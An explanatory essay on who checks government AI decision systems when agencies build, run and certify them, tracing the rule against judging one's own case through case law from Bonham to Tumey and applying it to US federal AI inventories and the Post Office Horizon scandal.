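# Who Controls the Controller When Governments Adopt AI Decision Systems

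## Government AI decision systems and who builds, runs and checks them

Governments use software to decide, or to help their staff decide, who receives a housing allowance, which tax returns an inspector opens and which visa applicants an officer questions. In the broad sense, an AI decision system is any software that makes, recommends or ranks official decisions about people, whatever technique it uses. The public body that runs such a system often also tests it, answers complaints about it and assures the public that it works. When the decision-maker is a person, lawyers object to that arrangement under the old rule that nobody may judge their own case (*nemo iudex*). How far the objection applies when software makes part of the decision depends on how the software works, who can change it and who can notice when it goes wrong.

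### Kinds of system

The oldest systems follow fixed rules. Programmers turn a statute or policy into instructions, such as "if monthly income is above this limit, cut the payment by half the excess", and the program applies them to every case. The same facts always give the same answer. If the answer is wrong, a person with access to the code can find the line that caused it, and the error will have affected everyone that line applies to.

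To build a learned risk score, developers instead give a program past cases with known outcomes, such as claims later found to be overpaid, and the program fits a formula that estimates how likely the same outcome is in a new case. Somebody then chooses the score above which an official opens an inquiry. The program, rather than a person, sets the formula's weights based on the past cases. Those cases reflect the agency's earlier choices about whom to investigate, so a neighbourhood that inspectors visited often can look riskier than one they left alone.

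Language-model agents are the newest of these systems. A language model generates text after training on a very large amount of it, and an agent is a language model with tools that let it search a database, open a case file or send a letter. Officials direct the agent with written instructions in ordinary language. It might read a claimant's correspondence, compare it with the regulations and draft a refusal. Two runs on the same file may give different results, and the supplier may replace the underlying model while the agency's instructions remain unchanged.

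Much of the case law on government software concerns programs that follow fixed rules, some so simple that few engineers would call them AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, excludes such programs from its definition of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI, M-25-21, says the definition does not cover systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".

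The rulings still bear on AI because the law governs how officials use their power, whatever programming technique they choose. A court reviewing a benefit cut can ask whether the agency had the legal authority to make it and whether the claimant could learn the grounds, and both questions stay the same when a model replaces a formula. Fixed rules are also easier to explain. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), administrators can trace an odd database result step by step, but the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or reproduce. An agency that could not explain a program whose rules were all written by people is unlikely to find a learned model easier. The rulings are a weaker guide to remedies, because making an agency publish its formula helps a claimant against a fixed-rule program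 but may do little against a language model.

Any of these techniques can be used to make an automated decision, in which no human takes a meaningful part, or to support an assisted decision, which an official makes after receiving the system's output. The distinction is hard to enforce, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. An assisted system can also become an automated one without any change to its code, if the people who checked it leave and nobody replaces them. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the description in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

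Under M-25-21, the strictest safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Having a human in the loop does not by itself take a system out of that category, but an agency can argue that the output was only one of several inputs. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the output did not form the principal basis of a decision. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency removed such uses from the high-impact category, while the border agency kept them there.

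In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, suggests in the same article that it would be much easier to draw the line at whether a system is part of the decision process at all. That line would cover many more systems, some of them trivial. But an outsider could check it from the workflow, which isn't possible with a test that depends on what weighed most in an official's mind.

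### Roles and points of control

The developer is the company or public body that builds or trains a system. The operator is the public body that uses the system to exercise its powers, such as a benefits agency or a police force. An overseer is any person or body whose job is to check the system or its decisions, such as an internal reviewer, auditor, regulator or tribunal. Role overlap occurs when one body, or several bodies under one command, holds two or more of these roles.

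A controller is anyone who can change, direct or stop a decision system. Data protection law uses "data controller" more narrowly, for the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Most decision systems have several controllers because the powers to change, direct and stop them are divided.

| Point of control | What it settles | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system looks for, such as overpayments but not underpayments | Operator, though the developer often turns a policy aim into something measurable |
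| Training data | Which past cases or texts the model learns from | Operator for a score built on agency records; developer for a language model |
| Thresholds | The score at which a payment stops or an inquiry opens | Operator |
| Instructions | What a language model should do with a case | Operator, within limits the developer has set |
| Updates | When the system changes, and how | Developer |
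| Contract terms | Who may test the system, see its data or restrict its use | Operator's purchasing staff and the supplier, by negotiation |
| Logs | What evidence survives of inputs, outputs and human actions | Whoever hosts the system |
| Appeals | Who can reverse a decision | Operator at first, then a tribunal or court |
| Power to switch off | Whether the system keeps running | Operator; a supplier can often withdraw the service, and a court may be able to forbid its use |

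The overseer appears late in that table. An outside overseer typically encounters a system through appeals of individual decisions, while the developer and the operator make the choices that shape thousands of later ones. The agency using the system also tends to keep the power to shut it down. M-25-21 requires an agency to discontinue a high-impact use that falls short of the minimum safeguards, but the agency itself documents whether the use falls short.

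### Four patterns of role overlap

Suppose a Housing Support Agency pays a rent allowance to 200,000 households and uses a risk score to choose which ones to investigate. At the current threshold, it investigates 2% of them, or 4,000 households. A manager could lower the threshold so that the agency investigates 5%, or 10,000 households, without a new law or a public announcement.

**An agency builds and checks its own system.** The agency's data team trains the scoring model, tests it and reports that 85% of its flags are correct. The team took 1,000 flagged households and counted a flag as correct if the household repaid the money, which 850 did. Perhaps 500 of those owed nothing and paid because they could not face a dispute, in which case the true figure is 35%. Nobody has lied, but the team has treated repayments the agency demanded as evidence that the households owed the money.

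M-25-21 addresses part of this problem. Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must obtain comments on the impact assessment from an independent reviewer who took no part in development. But the reviewer comes from "within the agency", and so is independent of the project team but not of the agency's leadership. The memorandum also encourages agencies to let the official who answers for a programme's results accept the risk on its behalf. This is reasonable because the official knows the programme and will take the blame if it fails, but the same official also has the most to gain from keeping the system in service.

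**A supplier provides both the system and the evidence that it works.** The Housing Support Agency now buys its score from a company, which will not disclose the model. The agency sends the company 5,000 old cases and receives a report on how well the score did. M-25-21 expressly allows an agency without access to the code, model or data to test a system this way, by "providing evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining results", or by querying the service and observing the outputs. An agency that queries the service runs the test itself, whereas sending the data away lets the supplier evaluate its own system. The memorandum advises agencies to make sure that vendors do not train directly on the test data, but this helps only if the agency can find out whether they have.

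Brookings found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the US federal AI uses in full operation, among those whose entries gave any information about development. For uses not yet in operation, in-house work and contracting were about equally common. Dedyaev (2026) compares thirty federal, state and city cases in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* and argues that heavy reliance on private vendors widens the information gap between supplier and government and limits independent auditing.

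**A central office both promotes and supervises AI.** Suppose a national digital office pays for an agency's new system, publishes yearly figures on how fast departments are adopting AI, and decides whether the system is safe enough to use. Each time the office rejects a system, it lowers its own adoption figures.

In the US, M-25-21 requires every agency to have a Chief AI Officer, who must both promote the adoption of AI and oversee compliance with the safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the policy describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They may also waive a safeguard if they find in writing that it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary, which lets outsiders object to the waiver but not block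 it.

M-25-21 presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening for federal jobs is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel office, encouraged agencies to use AI in hiring and advised that using it to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). This advice is compatible with M-25-21 if a person really weighs each application, but the same office is both promoting the tools and advising agencies on whether the stricter rules apply.

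**The reviewer of a decision relies on the same model that made it.** The Housing Support Agency's language model misreads a clause in a tenancy agreement and drafts a refusal, which an official signs. When the tenant asks for a review, a different official opens the file and first sees the same model's summary of the case, which contains the same misreading. Because the summary matches the refusal, it appears to confirm the decision.

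Suppose the model wrongly refuses one claim in twenty, and a reviewer who reads the papers independently misses one in twenty of those errors, for unrelated reasons. If every case went to review, about one in 400 would end in a mistaken refusal. If the reviewer instead follows the model's summary, the figure stays near one in twenty, and the review adds very little. M-25-21 provides for "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, for people affected by high-impact systems, but its appeals clause does not require the reviewer to work without the model. This overlap is probably the hardest of the four to document, because a signed review looks the same whether the reviewer read the papers independently or followed the model.

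### The scale of government use

The fullest public count comes from the United States, where agencies must list their AI uses every year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611. GovExec calculates growth of 105% from a 2024 figure of 1,757. Brookings puts the growth at 69%, which fits the 2024 total of roughly 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The sources also give different numbers of reporting agencies, either 41 or 56.

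Both growth rates reflect more than new activity. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, which the agency told FedScoop was due to fuller reporting, not a change in what it does. A "use case" is also not always a working system. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside recount of OMB's file, finds 1,040 in operation, 440 in pilots, 1,479 not yet deployed and 314 retired, which leaves several hundred with no clear stage. The federal inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's definition of AI excludes software that runs purely on fixed rules. The inventory therefore both overcounts and undercounts the systems used in decisions about people.

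Science is the largest category, and most entries don't involve decisions about anyone's entitlements. AI Analytics counts 285 uses in law enforcement and 56 in benefits processing. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 367 uses, ranging from clinical tools to systems that help process benefits, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). General-purpose language models have also spread quickly. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

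Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but the agencies judged that they were not. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445, while the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed the most uses of any agency, reported two. Agencies are supposed to describe testing, monitoring and appeals for their high-impact uses, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics counted all 445, including those not in operation, and found that agencies reported an established independent review for 37 and an established appeal process for 16, with about seven in ten entries left blank. A blank entry does not prove that the safeguard is missing, and some of these systems were not yet in use. But the whole inventory consists of agencies reporting on their own systems, and OMB,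 which receives the reports, is also pressing agencies to use more AI.

Other countries publish different information, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the American ones. Britain has a transparency standard, under which public bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reported 125 by April 2026. The technology minister Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that no single mechanism counts the tools actually in use. The standard is set by policy, not statute, and the government enforces it by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before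 they can get funding for a tool within its scope.

The Dutch register is broader, covering algorithms as well as AI. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions from 513 organisations in June 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions eleven months earlier. Only 41 were labelled "high-risk AI system", while 653 were labelled "impactful algorithms". These labels need some caution because the Dutch data protection authority has found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The Netherlands also has a rare outside count to compare with its register. In October 2024 the national Court of Audit published an investigation of 70 central government bodies, which together had named 433 current or past AI systems. DataGuidance reports that 5% of those were in the register,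 though not all of them had to be.

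## The rule that no one may judge their own case

Lawyers have long distrusted the kind of self-reporting that fills the inventories and registers. A Roman imperial decree of 376 ruled that nobody should decide their own case, and Justinian's code repeated the rule in the sixth century. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, notes that an older Roman code seems to have derived the idea from a rule of evidence that no man should testify for himself. That rule fits an agency vouching for its own software rather well. But English and American judges gave the maxim its practical force by using it to set decisions aside.

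### From Bonham to Tumey

Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge doctor of medicine, practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College's censors, who policed the profession, fined him 100 shillings and later jailed him. He sued for false imprisonment. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), Coke gave five reasons for holding that the College's charter did not let the censors jail a man merely for lacking a licence. One was that they could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties" at once. They were judges because they passed sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because half of the forfeiture went to their side. Vermeule points out that this money presumably went to the College's treasury rather than to the censors themselves, so the leading English case on self-judging was about an institution's income.

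Coke added that the common law could void an Act of Parliament that was "against Common right and reason", but this view did not last in England. By the eighteenth century Blackstone, the standard commentator on English law, held that no court could override what Parliament had plainly enacted. An English agency can therefore defend checking its own work if a statute clearly tells it to. American judges can go further and strike down a statute that denies due process of law.

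The next major case began as a dispute over just under four acres of land along a canal. William Dimes, the lord of the manor, put a bar across the water and threw in a large quantity of bricks. The canal company sued him and won before the Vice-Chancellor, a judge below the Lord Chancellor. Lord Chancellor Cottenham affirmed the order on appeal. He owned shares in the company worth several thousand pounds, which Dimes did not know and Cottenham had forgotten. The House of Lords reversed Cottenham's decree in *William Dimes* (1852). Nobody accused him of favouring the company. The case note *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* records Lord Campbell's remark that no one could suppose the shares had influenced him in the remotest degree.

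The Lords did not extend the objection to the Vice-Chancellor, whom they called "subordinate to, but not dependent on" the Lord Chancellor. Reviewers inside a government agency are always subordinate to its head. Many also depend on that person for pay and promotion, and on the reasoning in *Dimes*, a court should worry about that dependence rather than their subordination.

In *The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924), decided in November 1923, the King's Bench Division extended the rule beyond ownership. Police had charged a motorcyclist named McCarthy with dangerous driving after he collided with another rider. The magistrates' deputy clerk, who advised them on law, was a partner in the firm of solicitors suing McCarthy for damages over the collision. The clerk went out with the magistrates while they considered their verdict. They convicted McCarthy, fined him £10, and later swore that the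 clerk had said nothing about the case. Lord Chief Justice Hewart believed them but quashed the conviction because justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". If the magistrates had asked for advice, the clerk could not have given it without compromising one of his two roles.

McCarthy would have lost if his solicitor had known of the connection and kept quiet, since a party can waive the objection. The magistrates said that if anyone had raised it in time, they would have adjourned and borrowed a clerk from a neighbouring division, so a disinterested replacement was available with a short delay.

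In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the judge had a financial interest in convicting the defendant. During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor offences from anywhere in their county, without a jury, and split the fines between the state and the village. The mayor of North College Hill, population 1,104, received $12 in costs for convicting Tumey and would have received nothing for acquitting him. Over about seven months he made $696.35 this way, on top of his salary, while the village took in $4,471.25 for general uses. When a majority of the village's voters petitioned against the ordinance that set up this "Liquor Court", he replied that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money.

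Chief Justice Taft reversed the conviction because the mayor gained personally from each conviction and because his responsibility for the village's finances gave him an official motive to convict and to fine heavily. Taft wrote that a procedure denies due process if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to tilt the balance against the accused. He reversed even though the evidence of guilt was strong and Tumey had received the minimum fine.

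Taft limited the ruling in *Tumey*, saying that a mayor may hold both executive and judicial power where the fines are too small to matter to the village. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by a mayor on a fixed salary, whose connection to the city's fines and financial policy was too remote for the Court to presume bias. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), however, the Court applied *Tumey* to another mayor's court and disagreed with the Ohio judges who had found the mayor impartial.

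### Four meanings of bias

Actual bias means that the decision-maker favoured one side or had decided in advance. It is hard to prove because the best evidence is the decision-maker's private thoughts. Dimes, McCarthy and Tumey all won without proving actual bias.

If a court finds that a judge has a real financial stake in the outcome of a case, it disqualifies the judge without asking whether the stake made a difference. Lord Browne-Wilkinson (1999), in the leading opinion in the second *Pinochet* ruling, calls this "automatic disqualification".

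Apparent bias covers judges who have no such stake but whose circumstances, such as a friendship with a party, cast doubt on their impartiality. Since *Porter v Magill* (2002), English courts have asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The judge's own opinion does not settle the matter. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a state judge had refused three times to withdraw from an appeal by a company whose chairman had supported his election campaign. The judge said he had found nothing showing bias. The U.S. Supreme Court held that due process required him to withdraw.

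The *Pinochet* ruling extended automatic disqualification beyond financial interests. The House of Lords set aside its own earlier decision against Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean head of state, because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had joined the case to argue against Pinochet. Nobody stood to gain financially, but Browne-Wilkinson saw no reason to treat a shared cause differently from a financial stake. He also stressed that the facts were exceptional and that judges could still hear cases about charities they supported.

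Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean the gap between the true value and the average of an estimate over many repetitions. People who study decision systems also use the word for unequal error rates, as when a risk score wrongly flags 6% of honest households in one district and 2% in another. Either fault can occur when no one has an interest in the result. A university laboratory with nothing to gain could build a score with both faults, and the legal objection would not apply to it. The objection would apply to an official whose bonus depends on the launch, even if the score that official certified had neither fault.

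When an interested party chooses how to measure success, the result can be statistically biased in its favor. The imaginary Housing Support Agency, for example, overstated its accuracy by 50 percentage points because it counted repayments as proof of debt.

### Combined functions and the rule of necessity

Applied strictly, the rule would stop many agencies from working. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state medical board that investigated doctors, had charges brought against them and then decided those charges. The board closely resembled the College of Physicians in Bonham's case. The Court held that combining these functions does not, "without more", violate due process. According to Vermeule, the justices feared that a contrary rule would invalidate too many procedures that were working well. Unlike the College, which received a share of the forfeiture,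 the board earned no income from its main sanction, which was suspending a doctor's licence.

American law keeps some of the roles apart. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not also decide it, though the Act exempts agency heads. Mitchell Hamline's *Combination of Investigatory and Adjudicative Functions* (2015), a guide to the law in Minnesota, explains that courts presume officials can decide on the hearing evidence alone unless someone shows actual bias. The state's court of appeals has still cautioned agencies against letting their own advocate take any part in the decision.

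American law broadly allows an agency to use a model to pick cases and then decide those cases itself. A challenger has to show something more, such as income from the penalties or a decision-maker who has already made up their mind. But this protection rests on the presumption that officials can put the investigator's theory aside and look at the evidence afresh. A fixed model cannot do that, because it returns the same risk score whenever it receives the same data. The presumption may protect the official who signs the decision, but it is not a reason to trust the score.

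Judges also sit in their own cases when nobody else can. American federal judges have decided lawsuits over whether Congress unlawfully cut judicial pay, although every one of them stood to gain. They relied on the common-law rule of necessity, which does not disqualify a judge on a ground that would disqualify every judge. The Lords reasoned somewhat similarly in *Dimes*. Cottenham had to enrol the decree before an appeal could reach them, and they treated his enrolment as valid despite his shares. In *Tumey*, Taft did not need to consider necessity because other judges could have heard the case. Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary even for pay disputes, since a lawsuit that only interested judges can hear could go unheard.

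An agency might plead necessity on the ground that only it or its supplier has the model and the data. This plea is weak if the agency signed the contract that keeps everyone else out, because the agency then created the necessity. Federal judges can plead necessity when they hear cases about judicial pay because all of their colleagues have the same conflict of interest, which the judges did not create.

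### The argument for applying the rule to AI

None of these cases concerned software, so extending the rule to an agency that vouches for its own AI decision system requires an argument, given below.

Premise 1: The operator has a stake in the system being found sound.

Premise 2: Certifying that the system is sound is a form of judging.

Premise 3: The stake distorts that judgment.

Premise 4: A disinterested checker is available.

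Conclusion: Someone other than the operator should decide whether the system is sound.

How well the rule works depends on how much the judge overlaps with the party that has a stake in the case. For example, the Housing Support Agency might add a $150 penalty to every overpayment it recovers and keep the money. It might instead charge no penalties and have only its reputation at stake. Or its language model might draft refusals and then review them.

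Premise 1 is easiest to defend for the agency that keeps its penalties. If 85% of the 4,000 households it investigates each year pay, the agency collects $510,000. If a proper test showed that only 35% owed anything, and the agency charged only those households, it would collect $210,000. Admitting the fault would therefore cost it $300,000 a year. The example is realistic, since Michigan's unemployment agency had penalty income from an automated fraud system. A court would still ask who signs the certificate. A data analyst on a fixed salary resembles the mayor in *Dugan*. A chief executive who must balance the agency's budget is closer to the mayor in *Tumey*, though that mayor also received a personal fee.

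An agency that only wants to save face has a stake in the everyday sense, but less clearly in law. *Pinochet* shows that the interest need not be financial, but Browne-Wilkinson tied his ruling to a judge with an active role in an organisation allied to one of the parties. A more promising argument is that the agency is itself a party. When a tenant complains that the system got her case wrong, the agency is on the other side of the dispute, and the oldest form of the rule bars a party from judging the dispute, even when no money is involved. But this argument would also bar every internal review of a government decision, and *Withrow* permits a good deal more than internal review.

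Premise 1 fails for the model that reviews its own drafts, because a language model has no budget, salary or reputation to protect. The agency may have an interest in using one model for both jobs to save money, but that is a separate objection. The problem with the arrangement is that the model may repeat its own misreading, which would be just as likely if nobody cared about the result. American courts would not normally treat the equivalent in a human judge as bias. Under *Liteky v. United States* (1994), opinions that a judge forms during the proceedings are not usually grounds for disqualifying the judge. A tenant in this position has a good argument that she never got a real review, but that argument doesn't rest on the rule against judging one's own case.

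Premise 2 has some surprising support. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), the Attorney General had certified that a federal employee who was sued had been acting within the scope of the job, which would have made the employee immune. The Supreme Court thought that the Attorney General would be a judge in her own cause if courts could not review the certificate. Vermeule calls this description "highly strained", since at most she was favouring other federal employees.

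Two older rulings, which Taft discussed in *Tumey*, are closer to the situation of an agency looking for overpayments. Ohio paid county auditors a 4% fee for adding omitted property to the tax list. The state's supreme court found that the auditor was not judging his own case, because he was a taxing officer with no case of his own to decide, and the taxpayer could have the whole matter heard again. A federal court reached the opposite conclusion.

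Whether the rule applies probably depends on how the agency uses the certificate. A statement before launch that a score meets its accuracy target looks like ordinary management. Once the agency cites that statement to reject a tenant's complaint, it is deciding a dispute, whether or not it receives penalty income. The model's review of its own draft also works as a judgment if the official who signs it merely follows the summary, although the official is still the judge in law.

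The legal rule and the policy argument differ on Premise 3. The judges in *Dimes* and *Tumey* acted as a precaution, without finding that the stake had distorted anything. Their approach is in the spirit of Hobbes, who wrote that an arbitrator who profits from one side's victory has taken "an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe". Someone who wants new safeguards for government AI, however, has to show that the distortion is large enough to justify the safeguards' cost.

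It is easy to see which way penalty income is likely to distort an agency's judgment, but concern for reputation can push it either way. An agency that fears a scandal may hide a bad test result, or it may test more thoroughly to avoid the scandal. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, Roger Sherman worried that legislators who set their own pay would set it too low, which makes sense only if voters are watching. Anyone can look up a legislator's salary, but hardly anyone outside an agency can see where it has set a risk threshold or which cases it left out of a test. Concern for reputation therefore seems likely to lead to careful testing where outsiders can inspect the tests, and to concealment where they cannot.

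The self-reviewing model has no stake that could distort its judgment. It might still approve its own drafts too readily, which the agency can test by having it review comparable drafts from another source and comparing the approval rates.

Premise 4 depends on the technology and the contract. An agency whose score was trained on its own records can give both the score and the records to a public audit office, if the office has staff who can test them. If a supplier controls the model, an outside checker may only be able to send it test cases and read the answers. Strictly speaking, even a government auditor has an interest in the penalties, since they help fund the treasury that pays auditors. Courts have sensibly treated that interest as too small to matter. Taft quoted a South Carolina ruling that "a most eminent calculator" would have trouble working out each citizen's share in a $20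 fine.

The model that reviews its own work has the best available checker, an official who reads the tenant's papers before seeing any summary. So Premise 4 is strongest in the case where Premise 1 fails.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if handing the job to the disinterested checker would do more good than harm.

### Vermeule's objection

Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, calls the rule that no one may judge their own case "a misleading half-truth". He denies that it is even a presumption with exceptions, because the exceptions are everywhere. American legislators set their own pay and, in many states, draw their own electoral districts. Judges rule on motions accusing them of bias. Agencies decide cases they brought under rules they wrote. In his view, showing that an arrangement makes someone a judge in their own case is not enough to condemn it.

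Vermeule argues that some violations of the rule are unavoidable because somebody must have the last word. In 1816 Justice Joseph Story faced the complaint that federal courts reviewing state courts would be judging the extent of their own power, but without that review the state courts would be judging the extent of theirs. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Vermeule quotes, makes the general point that unless appeals go on for ever, some institution must make the final decision, and in doing so it rules on whether its own view is acceptable.

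In other settings a neutral body is conceivable, but politicians will not leave it neutral. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate fired the chair of the state's independent commission for drawing electoral districts. Outsiders are not always impartial either. James Landis, who defended the combined powers of the New Deal agencies, argued that judges brought in to correct the agencies would impose the opinions of an earlier generation.

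Where a neutral decision-maker does exist, Vermeule considers the drawbacks of using one. The first is expense. Players in local tennis tournaments call their own lines in the early rounds because referees are expensive, even though the calls become more self-serving as the match goes on. A neutral decision-maker may also have less expertise, since the people with a stake in a subject have the most reason to learn about it. Finally, giving a decision to an outsider can reduce independence. Alexander Hamilton said that "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid," and the framers let Congress set its own pay partly because they feared what the states would do with that power.

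His last item is institutional "energy", roughly how much an institution gets done. A self-interested official may act where a disinterested one would not bother, and sometimes the action is good for everybody. Delay matters too. Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though they might be his own accomplices, by arguing that losing a week during a rebellion could be fatal.

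Vermeule recommends asking what protections already exist and what another would add. He also points out remedies other than moving the decision elsewhere. For example, the framers let each house of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote.

Much of this applies to AI. The team that built a risk score may be the only people who know why a field in the records is blank before a certain year. An agency that has to wait for outside approval may leave a known error uncorrected. An outside checker that answers to a minister who is promoting AI could be worse than a conscientious internal one, so the legal protection of overseers matters.

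But the argument about the last word does not help operators much. It is strongest for supreme courts and legislatures, which have nobody above them. A housing agency has ministers, courts and a legislature above it, so the final decision on whether its system is sound need not be its own. The argument from expertise is stronger, but it conflates informing a decision with making it. The data team can explain the blank field to an outside tester, much as an expert witness explains a technical matter to a judge. Some of what the team knows will be hard to put into words and will get lost, which is a real drawback.

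In *Tumey*, Ohio's lawyers argued that sharing the fines with village officers encouraged them to enforce the law. Taft accepted that a state may reward informers and prosecutors for bringing cases, but it may not give the reward to the judge. An agency could likewise pay investigators for finding overpayments while making sure that no one who certifies the score or hears the appeals gains from the result.

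### Two questions for any overlap

After Vermeule's critique, the questions to ask about any overlap of roles are whether it can be avoided and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

The legislature can send the agency's penalties to the general treasury, which would probably remove the conflict of interest while letting the agency keep its experts and tests. The agency may then pursue overpayments less eagerly, and if the penalties were paying for its investigators, the legislature will have to find up to $510,000 elsewhere. Those drawbacks are probably modest compared with letting the agency gain $300,000 a year by not noticing a fault.

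The power to declare a system sound can move from the agency to another body, even though the agency will still care about its reputation. Whether it should move depends on what the system does. Requiring outside approval for a program that sorts incoming post would probably cost more than it saved by preventing errors. The case for outside approval is stronger for a score that can lead to thousands of families losing their rent allowance, but even there, requiring the agency to publish how it decided that a flag was correct may solve much of the problem at less expense. Any competent outsider would then notice that the agency was counting repayments as proof of debt.

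Self-interest isn't really an issue when a model reviews its own decisions, but the same two questions are still useful. The agency can avoid the overlap by having an official read the file unaided. Suppose 2,000 tenants a year ask for a review, 100 of the refusals are wrong, and the official catches 95 of them. At an hour per file, each corrected mistake takes about 21 hours of work. That time seems well spent when a family's rent is at stake, but much less so when the dispute is over a late fee of a few dollars.

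## Four public systems whose operators vouched for their own accuracy

The Housing Support Agency treated the money it collected as proof that people had owed it, and real public bodies have made the same mistake. Britain's Post Office, Australia's Department of Human Services, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency and the Dutch tax authority all used software to help find people who seemed to owe money, and all defended the results long after the accused began to complain. In each case, one body held roles that someone else could have held. But each case also had another serious fault, such as an unlawful policy or a rule that made the accused disprove the debt, which might have caused the damage no matter who did the checking.

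### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon is an accounting system that records every transaction at a post office branch and calculates how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The local manager, known as a subpostmaster, counted the actual cash and stock. If the branch was short at the end of a trading period, the manager had to pay the difference or have it deducted from future income. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), managers could not dispute a figure within the system. They had to ring a helpline, and the Post Office still treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt.

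Fujitsu and a company it took over built Horizon and held its detailed records. The state-owned Post Office ran the system. It also sent the auditors who found shortfalls, employed the investigators and, in England and Wales, prosecuted branch managers itself. It turned to Fujitsu for evidence that Horizon worked. One Fujitsu employee ended most of his witness statements by saying he fully believed that Horizon would "accurately record all data that is submitted to it". In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising on the prosecutions, told the Post Office that this witness had known of at least two bugs and had left them out. Clarke also advised the Post Office to collect all reports of Horizon faults in one place. The Post Office set up a weekly conference call to do this, and after the third call Clarke heard that someone had ordered the destruction of earlier minutes.

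The shortfalls Horizon showed were often false. In the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that 22 bugs had had lasting effects on branch accounts, and he called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's records without the manager knowing, and a transaction they inserted would look like the manager's own. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), in the first volume of its final report, counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation. Around 1,000 managers were wrongly convicted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, and the inquiry's chair saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

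Josephine Hamilton was convicted after Horizon wrongly showed a shortfall of £36,644 at her branch. She had called Horizon's helpdesk 26 times in under three years, and the Post Office's own investigator reported no evidence of theft. The Post Office still charged her with theft, along with 14 counts of false accounting. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed not to pursue the theft charge if she did so, repaid the money and did not blame the computer.

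The Post Office then used convictions like hers as evidence for Horizon. When the Post Office board sought assurance about press criticism of Horizon in January 2012, it was told, among other things, that the business had "won every criminal prosecution" that relied on the system's integrity. The Post Office was making the same error with guilty pleas that the Housing Support Agency made with repayments. The managers pleaded guilty without knowing about the bugs, so their pleas were not evidence of whether the money was missing.

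An internal report of August 2010 gives the best evidence that the overlap of roles mattered. In it, Rod Ismay considered an outside review of Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any investigation in court, and that if it seemed to doubt its own system, "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". An operator with no prosecutions to protect would have had less to fear from a review and would have learned something useful about its accounts. The Post Office did not appoint outside reviewers until 2012.

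The managers themselves did most to expose the fault. Some complained almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported their complaints in 2009. About 555 claimants eventually sued together. The Post Office had promised a full investigation to the MP of one claimant, Mrs Stubbs. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* reproduces a passage from Fraser's earlier judgment in which he found no sign of any inquiry beyond Fujitsu's own assurance that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

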